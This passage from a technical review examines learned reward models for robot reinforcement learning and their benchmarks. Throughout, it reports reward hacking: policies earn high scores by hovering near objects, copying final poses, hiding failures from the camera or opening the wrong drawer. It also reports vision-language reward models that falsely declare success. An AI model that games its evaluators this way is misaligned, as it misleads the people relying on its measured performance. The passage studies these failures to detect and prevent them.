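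A small test in a two-dimensional maze exposed the problem with this ordering. After training on 20 demonstrations, the network gave high values to places where no demonstrator had gone, and heading for higher values did not always lead to the goal. Yang and colleagues therefore added a classifier D(s), which estimates the probability that a state comes from a demonstration and not from the agent's practice. The complete reward is

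r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

When the classifier cannot tell the two apart, D is 0.5 and the second term is zero. If α is 1 and the network gives a strange state u = 6, as if the task were done, but D is only 0.1, the state's reward is −2.2, below the −0.69 of the starting frame. The classifier continues to train along with the policy, so the reward steadily falls for a state that the agent visits often and the demonstrator never did. In the maze, the combined reward removed the false peaks.

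On a real xArm, Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward with GAIL, which here uses the classifier without the ordering. Lower numbers are better throughout:

| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reach | Final distance, cm | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Push | Final distance, cm | 0 | 1.26 |
| Push round an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
| Open a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
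| Sweep | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Draw | Steps needed to learn | 79 | Failed |

Even the harder tasks took less than two hours of practice. The comparison shows that a classifier needs guidance from the ordering, but not how much the classifier adds to the ordering. In simulation, Rank2Reward clearly beat the other methods on four of eight Meta-World tasks, but a method that matches whole trajectories did noticeably better at pushing and opening a door.

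These policies did not use human video. Yang and colleagues trained a version of their reward model on 20,000 clips from Ego4D, using each clip's last frame as its goal. On four held-out clips, the reward rose with the right goal and did not rise consistently with another clip's goal. However, they had trained this version's classifier to predict whether a frame and a goal come from the same video, which it could often do by recognising the room. They list the difference between human hands and robot grippers as an unsolved problem.

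### Lowering the score on the agent's own frames

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, use one network for both jobs. It receives a starting frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g, and learns to predict the fraction (j − i)/(g − i). The prediction is a Gaussian, with a mean μ for progress and a standard deviation σ for uncertainty. The reward at each step is

r = μ − 0.4H

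where H is the entropy of the Gaussian, which grows with σ. The penalty can outweigh progress. A frame with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05 earns 1.13, while one with μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.2 earns 0.98. PROGRESSOR also pays this amount at every step, as in the first row of the table above, so a user who ended episodes at success would give the robot a reason not to succeed.

While the agent practices, Ayalew and colleagues keep training the network on demonstrations and on frames from the agent's recent attempts. For the frames from attempts, they set the target to 0.9 times the network's current estimate, a step they call push-back. An estimate of 0.8 gets a target of 0.72, and if the network reached its target ten times in a row, the estimate would fall to 0.28. The estimate for a frame that looks like a demonstration falls much less, because training on the demonstrations raises it again.

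The test covered six simulated Meta-World tasks, with 100 successful robot videos per task and no reward from the environment. PROGRESSOR overtook Rank2Reward and the other methods on opening a drawer and hammering after 10% of the training. Push-back helped most with hammering and opening a door. On the easy reaching task, the return fell later in training, though less without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the policy had become so good that push-back was penalising behaviour much like the demonstrator's.

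*TimeRewarder* later found errors in both Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR. In one failed attempt, a simulated arm moved as if opening a window but never touched the handle. Rank2Reward scored the attempt wrongly because it looked similar to a successful one, and PROGRESSOR gave high rewards early on. In another, the arm grasped a ball but never lifted it, and PROGRESSOR's estimate levelled off near its maximum after the grasp. These two attempts were hand-picked, but TimeRewarder also outperformed both methods, among others, in RL on the same benchmark. When TimeRewarder's network was trained only on frames in forward order, it did much worse on two tasks where failed grasps are common.

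### Human video and a robot's own practice

Unlike Rank2Reward, PROGRESSOR helped train a real robot after learning only from human video. Ayalew and colleagues trained it on about 1.29 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS. They also replaced some current frames with frames from unrelated videos and gave these a target of −1, so that the network would learn to recognise images that did not belong to the task. A UR5 arm then learned four tasks, each from 20 successful and 20 failed remote-controlled demonstrations. The failures included missing the drawer handle by a few centimetres and leaving a block halfway to its target.

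The policies learned to copy the recorded actions, weighted by exp(0.1r), where r is the reward. Over 20 attempts per task, policies trained with PROGRESSOR's rewards succeeded more often on all four tasks than those trained with VIP's rewards, R3M's rewards or equal weights. The leads were largest in pushing a block and moving a cup. In the drawer recordings, PROGRESSOR's rewards differed more between good and bad attempts than VIP's or R3M's did, starting at about the point where the bad attempts went wrong.

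This is useful evidence that a score from human video can sort a robot's successes from its failures. The comparison with VIP is less certain. Ayalew and colleagues used the same factor of 0.1 for every method, but VIP's reward is the change in score between neighbouring frames, while PROGRESSOR's is the score itself. Unless the rewards had similar scales, VIP's weights may have been nearly equal, which would make its policy close to ordinary copying.

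They used push-back only in simulation, where the demonstrator and the learner had the same body. With human demonstrations and a robot learner, push-back could lower the score of a gripper that had finished the task, because the demonstrations would keep scores high only for frames with hands in them. Rank2Reward's classifier has the same problem, since it could identify every robot frame by the gripper alone. If D were 0.01 for all of them, the classifier would subtract 4.6 at every step, in good and bad states alike. It would no longer correct the ordering, and the fixed penalty per step would again give the policy an incentive to end episodes early.

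A later variant, *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026), goes further by pushing progress estimates for the agent's frames towards a mean of zero with high uncertainty, whatever the current estimate. Its reward is the discounted change in estimated progress, with no task reward, so any preference between policies must come from how episodes end or from changes to the score during training.

Robo-Dopamine includes an optional check that estimates progress twice, once forward from the start and once backward from the goal. If the two estimates differ, as they tend to in unfamiliar states, the system largely keeps its previous score. The check does not depend on whether a human or a robot produced the frame, so a robot would not lose reward just for having a gripper. But both estimates come from the same network, so they can also both be wrong in the same way.

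## Rewards that follow appearance or elapsed time

In a video of someone closing a drawer, the hand approaches its final position and time passes as the drawer slides in. If every training video shows a success, a learned reward could track any of these changes and fit the videos equally well.

Suppose three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each frame: the fraction of the video elapsed (T), how close the arm is to its final pose (A) and how far the drawer has closed (D). A scorer learns a weighted sum of them:

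score = aT + bA + cD, with a + b + c = 1

If all three rise together in successful videos, they always equal the progress label, so every choice of weights fits perfectly. Only c measures the task. Other videos separate the three numbers. The table gives their values at the last frame:

| Video | T | A | D | Final score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Successful attempt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First frame frozen for the length of an attempt | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |
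| Successful attempt played backwards | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |
| Failed attempt of equal length, arm in its final pose | 1 | 1 | 0 | a + b |
| Successful attempt, edited so that the drawer stays open | 1 | 1 | 0 | a + b |

The correct final score is 0 in every row but the first. Frozen and reversed videos can show whether a reward relies on elapsed time, but not whether it relies on the arm, because the arm and the drawer both end where they started. Only the last two rows test the arm separately from the drawer. The failed attempt has to be as long as the successful one, since a shorter one might score lower only because less time has passed. Real networks don't compute a weighted sum, but they can also fit successful videos by relying on the drawer, the arm, elapsed time or a mix of these.

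Models that take an instruction also need to be tested on the same video with the wrong instruction. A video of a closing drawer should score near 0 for "turn on the tap". A model that ignores the instruction would still give it a high score.

### Elapsed time

Many progress labels, including those of *TimeRewarder*, are just elapsed time. Zhang and colleagues object that real progress is uneven, because finishing a subgoal can advance the task suddenly, while careful alignment produces a long plateau.

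*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) measured how well elapsed time alone predicts progress. For two repetitive tasks, it predicted the number of completed repetitions at each step using the most common count at that time in other demonstrations. This was correct 89% of the time on one task and 80% on the other, roughly twice as often as always guessing the single most common count. The paper also found that a policy with memory overestimated its progress after an idle period. The demonstrations contained almost no idle periods, so nothing in training discouraged this.

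These were trained policies, but a reward model could learn the same shortcut from the same demonstrations. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 evaluators on recordings of real robots and found that step-by-step scores followed the course of an attempt more closely than the state of the task. That result comes from scoring recorded video, without training a policy on the scores.

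The simplest test is to insert a pause in the video and check that the score stays level. To get this behaviour, *Event2Reward* trains an extra output to predict whether progress is rising, steady or falling over recent frames. GVL shuffles frames and ReWiND reverses videos, which also makes elapsed time a less useful cue, but the arm and the object still move together in a reversed video.

### The arm's final pose

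If the arm finishes every demonstration in the same place, a learned reward can easily track the arm's position instead of progress on the task, especially when the arm takes up more of the image than the object does. This failure can also affect the trained policy. In HOLD's puck task and in one run of cloth folding with VIP's reward, policies copied the arm's final pose without completing the task.

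The most direct test is to remove the object's motion from a video but keep the arm's. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in simulation. It took attempts in which a robot stacked the wrong cube and re-rendered the frames with that cube in its starting position, so the arm seemed to carry nothing. Robometer's average score fell from 0.67 to 0.01. For attempts that opened the wrong drawer, it fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

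Robometer therefore assigned little reward for arm motion alone in these tasks. The test is informative because the arm follows the same path in both versions, which an ordinary failed attempt can't guarantee. The same procedure, applied to the correct object in a successful attempt, would show how much of VIP's or HOLD's reward comes from the arm.

### The hand leaving the frame

People often withdraw their hands once they have finished a task. If most training clips end this way, an empty scene becomes a sign of success, and a scorer may raise its estimate when the hand leaves, whether or not the object has moved. A robot arm that stays in view after finishing might then never receive the last part of the reward.

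No published experiment seems to have measured this cue on its own. A suitable test would use two clips. In one, a hand reaches in, changes nothing and withdraws, which should score low. The other stops just after the task is complete, with the hand still in view, and should score high.

A model can also take an obstructed view as evidence of success, a related error that has been easier to observe. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that general vision-language models sometimes mistook an occluded object for one the robot had lifted. Policies trained on those models' scores could exploit the mistake by blocking the camera's view.

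### The background of the goal image

Rewards based on a goal image depend on the whole scene, including objects unrelated to the task. Suppose an embedding has one part for the task and an independent part for the background. The task part starts at distance 3 from the goal and ends at 0. If the background matches the goal image, the total distance also falls from 3 to 0. If the background differs by 4, the total distance falls only from √(3² + 4²) = 5 to 4. Under VIP's formula, completing the task then earns a third of the reward it would earn with a matching background.

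The robot might also lower the distance by moving an irrelevant cup to its position in the goal image. With XIRL's squared distance, a fixed background difference adds the same penalty to every step. This doesn't change the reward gap between two states, but it can make ending an episode early more attractive.

Zhang and colleagues warn that visual goals are sensitive to viewpoint, body, object appearance and scene layout. Direct measurements of how the goal image's background affects the reward are lacking. The closest results come from Kumar, Protopapa and their colleagues, who tested XIRL with colour changes, but these altered the objects as well as the scene. A cleaner test would score the same successful and failed attempts against several goal images that differ only in background. If the reward doesn't depend on the background, the successful attempts should outscore the failed ones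 by about the same margin for each image.

### What happened when XIRL learned from failures

XIRL has no way to distinguish failed attempts from successes, so adding failures to the training videos may not fix the problem. Mattson and colleagues tested XIRL after training it on both.

The researchers took policies trained on the true reward in the X-MAGICAL sweeping task and made their actions increasingly random. This produced 200 training videos and 400 test videos for each body, with equal numbers for each count of blocks that reached the zone, so most videos showed an incomplete task. The researchers trained the reward models on the gripper, long stick and short stick, then used each reward to train the medium stick for 250,000 steps, with five random seeds.

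When XIRL trained on 200 successful videos per body, the medium stick consistently pushed all three blocks into the zone and did better than it did with the true reward. With the mixed videos, the policy failed to bring even one block near the zone. The mixed videos caused this failure through the encoder alone, because Mattson and colleagues computed the goal embedding from known goal states in both the mixed and feedback-based methods.

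Mixed XIRL's reward rose sharply at the end of one failed attempt. Mattson and colleagues suggest that temporal cycle-consistency had trained the encoder to place the last frames of failures and successes close together, so it treated every ending as a success.

The TCC loss makes this plausible. Suppose the object is at positions 0, 2 and 4 in the three frames of a successful video, but stays at 0 throughout a failed one. If the encoder outputs the true position, the last frame of the successful video has no match in the failed one. Its soft neighbour is 0, which cycles back almost to frame 1, giving a loss of about 3.9 for that frame and an average of 1.6 over the successful video. An encoder that ignores the object and outputs 0, 2 and 4 for both videos has an average loss below 0.001. When the data include failures, TCC therefore favours the encoder that ignores the object.

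Mattson and colleagues observed the collapse in trained policies but plotted the misleading reward on only one failed attempt, so it remains a hypothesis that the reward caused the collapse. A change of body is a less likely cause, because mixed XIRL ranked recorded attempts by the unseen medium stick about as well as those by the three training bodies (Kendall's tau of 0.61, compared with 0.57 to 0.69).

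### Preferences, ratings and triplets

Mattson and colleagues then compared three ways to use human judgements of the mixed videos. They generated all the judgements from the true reward, so the results don't reflect the errors and disagreements of real people.

**Preferences.** The first method, X-RLHF, dispenses with alignment and learns the reward directly from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of videos. The videos in a pair may show different bodies. If R₁ and R₂ are the total learned rewards of two videos, the model assigns the following probability to a preference for the first:

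P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Reward totals of 2 and 1 for two videos give a probability of 0.73 that the first is preferred. Training raises the probability of the recorded preferences. The simulated judge compared videos by their average true reward per step and preferred the higher one, because the long stick's videos were shorter than the others.

**Quality ratings.** XIRL-Buckets keeps TCC but groups the videos by quality and aligns only those in the same group, so a failure never has to match a success. Mattson and colleagues count about 600 ratings, one per training video, and give a five-point scale as an example of what a person might use. Their experiment used 18 groups of 32 videos, so it's uncertain how well the method would work with only five groups.

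XTriplets learns an embedding from rankings of three examples, then uses XIRL's distance to the goal as the reward. The printed loss trains the middle example to be closer to the best than to the worst. If the three examples have 3, 1 and 0 blocks in the zone, this would pull the one-block example towards complete success. The paper's text instead describes the best example as the anchor, which would avoid this problem, so the printed formula may be a mistake. Training used 32 triplets in each of 4,000 iterations, or 128,000 in total.

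The table gives ranking results on 400 test videos of the medium stick. Pairwise accuracy is the percentage of pairs that the total reward puts in the right order:

| Reward | Feedback | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy, % | Trained policy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| XIRL, successful videos | None | 0.78 | 84 | Consistently pushed in all three blocks |
| XIRL, mixed videos | None | 0.61 | 75 | Brought no block near the zone |
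| Goal classifier | None | 0.61 | 76 | Poor |
| X-RLHF | 5,000 preferences | 0.80 | 85 | Much better than mixed XIRL |
| XIRL-Buckets | About 600 ratings | 0.52 | 71 | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | 128,000 triplets | 0.44 | 67 | Poor, about level with the goal classifier |

XIRL-Buckets trained far better policies than mixed XIRL despite a lower rank correlation (0.52 versus 0.61). X-RLHF had the highest correlation, but its policies performed worse than those from XIRL trained on successes. The correlation compares total rewards over whole videos. A false rise in reward in the last few frames barely changes the total, but an RL agent can learn to reach the states that cause it and stay there.

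The paper gives conflicting accounts of how well XTriplets performed. The main results describe it as doing about as poorly as the goal classifier, but a later passage says it far outperformed both that classifier and mixed XIRL. The reward curves support the first account, since in a failed attempt XTriplets gave fairly high rewards to states that did not advance the task. Mattson and colleagues suspect that the mixed data or their simple distance measure caused the poor performance, because earlier work with triplets used a different measure.

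Like the true reward, X-RLHF's reward jumped whenever a block entered the zone and gave little guidance in between. Its policies learned to push as many blocks as possible at once, and the reward gave no strong incentive to continue after two blocks. XIRL trained on successes had a smoother reward that kept rising even while the agent went back for more blocks.

Quality ratings seem the most efficient option here, since they give nearly the same result as X-RLHF with roughly an eighth as many judgements. But rating a video on a fine scale may take longer than choosing between two videos. The medium stick was also an easy test of transfer because its length is intermediate.

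### Real mistakes and recoveries

Mattson and colleagues made failures by adding noise to good policies. The real mistakes that Wang and colleagues recorded for ReSTEP include empty grasps and dropped objects. The two tasks, which together make up about 15.7 hours of recordings, differ greatly in how many mistakes they contain:

| | Parcels | Medicine bottles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Episodes | 1,953 | 1,203 |
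| Episodes with a mistake | 18 | 245 |
| Marked errors | 18 | 400 |
| Test episodes | 196 | 120 |
| Test episodes with a mistake | 1 | 25 |

Human operators controlled the robot in all the parcel episodes. In 244 of the bottle episodes, a policy controlled it and a person stepped in when necessary. Most of the episodes with mistakes are among these 244.

The parcel task helps check whether a reward relies on the cues described above. The robot centres the parcel, turns it over, pushes it away and returns to its initial pose, so the arm looks much the same at 0% and 100% progress. Some parcels start in the centre or with the label already visible. These episodes begin with partial credit, so a score that always counts up from zero would be wrong at the start.

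REMORA deals with such ambiguity by keeping a memory for each camera. The memory has eight slots, each a list of numbers, which the network updates as follows:

1. It uses the old memory M to look up relevant parts of the new image and forms a candidate memory C.
2. It calculates a gate G between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory.
3. It mixes the two as (1 − G)M + GC and normalises the result. A gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old value.
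4. It adds information from the updated memory to the image features before predicting progress.

On parcels, this memory had an average error of 1.10 percentage points of progress, slightly better than the 1.14 for a fixed selection of four moments from the last three seconds and clearly better than the 1.49 for four consecutive frames. The models with fixed selections also briefly underestimated progress in an example that began with partial credit.

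The only existing model in the comparison was SARM, which Wang and colleagues trained on the same labels. They also tested a version of REMORA that outputs the median of its predicted distribution instead of the likely value closest to its previous estimate:

| Model | Parcels, error | Parcels, rank correlation | Bottles, error | Bottles, rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| REMORA | 1.10 | 0.999 | 3.31 | 0.959 |
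| REMORA with median output | 1.09 | 0.999 | 6.04 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 | 3.47 | 0.978 |

Errors are in percentage points. REMORA's estimates were much smoother than SARM's on both tasks, but they were only slightly more accurate on bottles, and SARM ordered the bottle frames better. Keeping each estimate close to the previous one made no useful difference on parcels, where the test set had only one mistake, but nearly halved the error on bottles.

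Wang and colleagues did not report a baseline that uses elapsed time alone, which is needed to interpret the rank correlations. In an episode without a mistake, the target always rises, so a frame counter would have a correlation of exactly 1. This is true of 195 of the 196 parcel tests. On bottles, the counter would match REMORA's 0.959 if its correlation averaged only 0.80 over the 25 episodes with mistakes. The average error is a better measure, but it mostly measures error during normal progress, because the marked mistakes make up only about 3% of the annotated bottle frames.

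In one example, the target fell during a mistake and later recovered, and REMORA's estimate followed it more closely than SARM's did. Reporting results separately for the marked mistakes would show how typical this is. REMORA's gate also receives the number of frames since the last update, so it could learn to track time. Freezing the video would help test whether it does.

Every ReSTEP episode ends in success, even those with mistakes. A model can learn from the dataset that progress sometimes falls, but there are no examples of a robot finishing its movements without completing the task. Wang and colleagues also compared only progress estimates and did not train a policy, so it's unknown whether an RL agent trained on REMORA's reward would learn to exploit its errors.

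### Policies that earned the reward without doing the task

Policies can learn to exploit such errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on rewards from a vision-language model learned to collect steadily more reward on a nut-assembly task but never completed it. The vision-language model repeatedly labeled the task complete when it was not.

Schroeder and colleagues observed the same pattern on a larger scale. They trained policies from random initial behaviour on 40 tasks, in four simulators and with a real robot, using only a reward model's scores. Policies trained on GPT-5's scores reached at least 50% success on 7 tasks, and those trained on Gemini's did so on 5. Many of the other policies received high progress scores but almost never succeeded. Because the reward at each step was the progress score, a policy could also collect more reward by lingering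 in high-scoring states.

The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. Most often, the models reported success when the images showed otherwise (42% for GPT-5 and 38% for Gemini 3 Pro). The models also gave credit for a convincing appearance, such as a gripper near a handle or an object lined up with its target (18% for GPT-5 and 20% for Gemini 3 Pro).

SOLE-R1 writes a short description of what has changed before estimating progress. Policies trained on its scores reached 50% success on 24 tasks. Its failures more often came from rewards that stayed low and gave the robot too little guidance. False judgements of success caused only 9% of failures, but credit for appearance still caused 15%.

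To make SOLE-R1's simulated training videos, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into expert demonstrations and calculated progress from the true positions of the gripper and object. For real videos, they could only reverse sections of successful demonstrations. When they removed the mistakes created by random actions and kept the reversals, policies exploited the reward more often, by hovering near objects, copying final poses or hiding the failure from the camera. This fits the weighted-sum example, in which a reversed success can't separate the arm's position from the object's.

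These results are also relevant to transfer to new bodies, because the policies learned online without a separate success signal. Schroeder and colleagues say that SOLE-R1 solved tasks with robots absent from its training, including the Sawyer arm in Meta-World. But their real videos came from Open X-Embodiment, which contains some Sawyer recordings, so whether the Sawyer was new to the model depends on which videos they selected. Unlike rewards such as XIRL's, the general models were not trained on videos specifically to score robots.

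### When success and the wrong behaviour rise together

A rising success rate can hide this kind of exploitation. Luo and colleagues trained simulated policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Their initial policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper one further in 14.1%. They then trained it with different rewards and measured the outcomes from the simulator:

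| Reward | Change in success, percentage points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The policies behaved much the same on a real Franka arm as in simulation. In 120 trials for each reward, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, and to 10.0% after training with true completion as the reward. Robometer's training data included Franka robots, so the failure can occur even on a type of robot the reward model was trained on.

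Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because most failures were easy to recognise. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the policy had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, close to chance. Other failures made up more than three quarters of the total, which kept the overall figure high.

Training favours outcomes that score above average. If the algorithm maximises reward while staying close to the initial policy, it multiplies the frequency of each attempt by exp(r/β), up to a common factor. Here r is the attempt's reward, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the initial one. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and the remaining failures about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.3, successes would rise from 17% to 38% of attempts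 and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 28%, while the remaining failures would become less common.

This calculation leads to a check that needs no training. Researchers run the initial policy, label its attempts and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures are likely to replace. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In one version of a cube-stacking task, it predicted that Robometer would encourage the wrong choice, and training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other versions, it predicted no increase, and training eliminated wrong-cube stacks.

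In a wrong-instruction test by Luo and colleagues, the instruction named the upper drawer, but Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer. The cause may be that Robometer identified the action but not which drawer the instruction meant. Training on videos of the same action on another object in the same scene could teach that distinction.

Putting the other objects back before scoring removed the extra failures in simulation. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as policies from ordinary Robometer training. The repair needs a simulator that can reset and redraw individual objects. The check is easier to use on hardware because a person can label the initial policy's attempts from video. In these studies, 120 to 512 attempts were enough, compared with 5,040 in a single training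 run.

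## Benchmarks and what their scores show

The check that predicted wrong-drawer failures needs labelled attempts by one policy at one task. Researchers more often compare reward models on fixed collections of recordings, which is much cheaper than training a policy with each model. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues divide evaluations into three groups:

- **Progress fidelity.** Does the score agree with a reference for how far the task has advanced?
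- **Robustness and generalisation.** Does the score keep its meaning when the task, camera view, scene or body changes?
- **Downstream utility.** Does the score help to train a policy, select data or plan actions?

Success in one group doesn't guarantee success in another. An accurate score may be too sparse, noisy or slow to train a robot, and a poorly calibrated one may still improve a policy. Policy results also depend on how the robot explores, which network it uses and how people reset the scene.

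### A frame counter with a perfect score

Fidelity can mean that a score matches a reference value, puts moments within a video in the right order, ranks separate attempts correctly, or changes when the instruction changes. Zhang and colleagues add the ability to recognise when a video does not show enough to judge progress.

Order within a successful video is the easiest of these to fake. Suppose a gripper spends three frames lining up with a drawer and closes it in the next two. In a failed attempt of the same length, the drawer never moves:

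| Score and attempt | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Rank correlation with time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drawer position, success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Frame counter, success | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Drawer position, failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Frame counter, failure | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

On the successful video, the frame counter does better than the accurate score, which loses points for staying level while the gripper lines up. The counter's weakness appears only when the test compares two attempts, because the counter gives both a final score of 1.

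Liang and colleagues report Robometer's correlation with time in successful videos, which is 0.94, and its Kendall's tau on the final scores of attempts. A program that only counted frames would have a correlation of 1, but its Kendall's tau would be 0 if the attempts were equally long.

The two measures also come apart in trained models. The following results compare Robometer trained only on progress labels with the full model, which also learns from comparisons and failed attempts:

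| Test robot | Correlation with time, progress labels only | Correlation with time, full model | Tau, progress labels only | Tau, full model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Franka, first laboratory | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Franka, second laboratory | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| SO-101 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

On the first Franka, the output of the model trained only on progress labels correlates strongly with time but ranks attempts little better than chance. On the SO-101, the additional training lowers the correlation with time but greatly improves the ranking. A high correlation with time on successful videos is therefore weak evidence that a reward distinguishes success from failure.

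### RoboRewardBench: many bodies, none held out

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test set, RoboRewardBench, along with reward models. The test set has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot and no human video. A model grades the video of a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The metric is the mean absolute error. If the five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

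The examples come from 23 sets of recordings. One, RoboArena, supplies 1,000 human-graded attempts by a Franka-based robot, including natural failures. The other 22 contain successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created lower-graded examples by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. One person then checked each example and discarded it if the grade did not fit.

For most bodies, the test contains no failed robot attempts. The overall error weights every set equally, so RoboArena accounts for only about 4% of the overall result even though it provides 35% of the examples.

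| Model | Overall error | RoboArena | Other sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.801 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.833 |

GPT-5 mini may have placed second partly because of how Lee and colleagues made the test. They used the same model to analyse the videos, plan the new instructions and reject examples it classified as wrongly graded. The human checkers also saw its reasoning. GPT-5 mini did worse than RoboReward-4B on RoboArena, where human evaluators gave the grades, but was well ahead of it on the other sets.

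The RoboReward models are tested only on embodiments they saw in training, because every dataset in the test also appears in their training data. Only the task descriptions are new. Errors still vary widely between datasets. RoboReward-8B has an error of 1.394 on recordings of two xArms handling a towel, about twice its average. This gap can't be attributed to the robots alone, because the datasets also differ in tasks and cameras.

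One of the paper's training experiments bears more directly on differences between robot bodies. Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model on RoboArena's graded attempts and the other robots' successes, leaving out the altered examples. Its error on RoboArena was 0.797, slightly lower than with the full data, but its overall error rose to 1.450. They conclude that failures from one type of robot are not enough. The model may also have learned to award a 5 whenever it recognised one of the other robots or their scenes, since every training video from those sets now had that grade.

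### Robometer's sets: three unseen robots

Liang and colleagues built two test sets. The larger one has 25,726 recordings from sources like those in the training data. Its failures are all simulated, so the researchers used it only to measure correlation with time.

The smaller set comes from three universities. The unseen SO-101, Trossen and Koch robots account for 207 of the 571 recordings the paper lists. These recordings are the clearest test of a held-out robot body in the current benchmarks.

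The set is small and uneven, however. The SO-101 result comes from 30 recordings and the Trossen result from 27, while one of the Franka sets has 304. The paper's text gives a total of 976 recordings and lists human hands as one of the embodiments, but its detailed results cover only the 571 robot recordings, so they don't show whether Robometer can rank human attempts.

Robometer has the highest average tau on this set, 0.64. RoboReward-4B comes slightly ahead of RoboReward-8B, the reverse of their order on RoboRewardBench. The change is larger for GPT-5 mini, which comes second on RoboRewardBench but ranked attempts poorly when Liang and colleagues used it to estimate progress from shuffled frames. RoboRewardBench requires a single grade for the outcome, while the other test requires a progress estimate for each frame. A model's rank therefore depends partly on how the test uses it.

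### OpenGVL, ManiRewardBench and newer sets

OpenGVL uses shuffled frames to test whether general vision-language models can recover the order of events. Lee and colleagues describe a leaderboard of 14 models on six tasks, all with successful demonstrations. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would give a failed attempt a lower score. Zhai and colleagues note that OpenGVL is aimed mainly at selecting and filtering training data.

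ManiRewardBench uses real robot recordings labeled with the timing of each subtask. According to Zhai and colleagues, it tests sensitivity to progress, detection of completed tasks and robustness across bodies. Subtask labels are a better reference than elapsed time because they can show when a robot has spent half the video on the first of four steps.

*TOPReward* (2026) reports that its method, which uses the probability of the answer "true", does much better on this benchmark than GVL with openly available models. It also reports results competitive with reward models trained on large robot datasets. On Robometer's smaller set, however, the method had a low tau. The difference may come from the recordings or from the prompt, since the method is sensitive to the prompt's format and answer word.

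When evaluating a single video, TOPReward rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A failed attempt with log-probabilities of −9, −8.5 and −8 then gets 0, 0.5 and 1, while a success with −9, −4 and −0.1 gets 0, 0.56 and 1. Rescaling preserves the order within each video but hides the large difference between the outcomes. It also requires the whole video, so the rescaled scores could not be used as reward while a robot is still acting. Liang and colleagues used the original scores to compare attempts, so rescaling does not explain the low tau.

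Among newer sets, ReSTEP adds real errors and recoveries by one type of robot. Zhai and colleagues have also released a benchmark called VPB with their HELP system. They argue that existing tests still leave room for longer tasks and more detailed labels. The main sets with published details compare as follows:

| Test set | Size | Types of robot | Holds out a whole body | Failed attempts | Reference |
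|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| RoboRewardBench | 2,831 | 14 | No | Natural ones from one type, altered successes from the others | Grades from 1 to 5 |
| Robometer, familiar sources | 25,726 | 5 | No | Simulated only | Time within successful videos |
| Robometer, new scenes | 571 | 5 | Yes, three | Yes | Three quality levels, and time within successes |
| ReSTEP | 3,156, of which 316 for testing | 1 | No | None, but some include errors and recovery | Stages and marked errors |

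### From recorded scores to trained policies

Lee and colleagues tested whether a lower grading error leads to a better policy. They trained a reward model on three simulated tasks, then fine-tuned policies with versions saved at different stages of its training. More accurate versions generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But the policies practised the same simulated tasks that the reward model had learned to grade, so the body did not change. In Mattson and colleagues' experiments with an unseen body, the reward with the better rank correlation could still train the worse policy.

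They also ran online RL on a real WidowX arm with a reward at the end of each attempt. The figures are success rates over 20 trials:

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, starting policy | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The row for human judgement shows how much the RL algorithm could achieve with a reliable success signal. Gemini Robotics-ER, a general model with additional training on robot data, sometimes made obvious errors. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed shut. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the video, it produced a description of the gripper grasping the handle and pulling.

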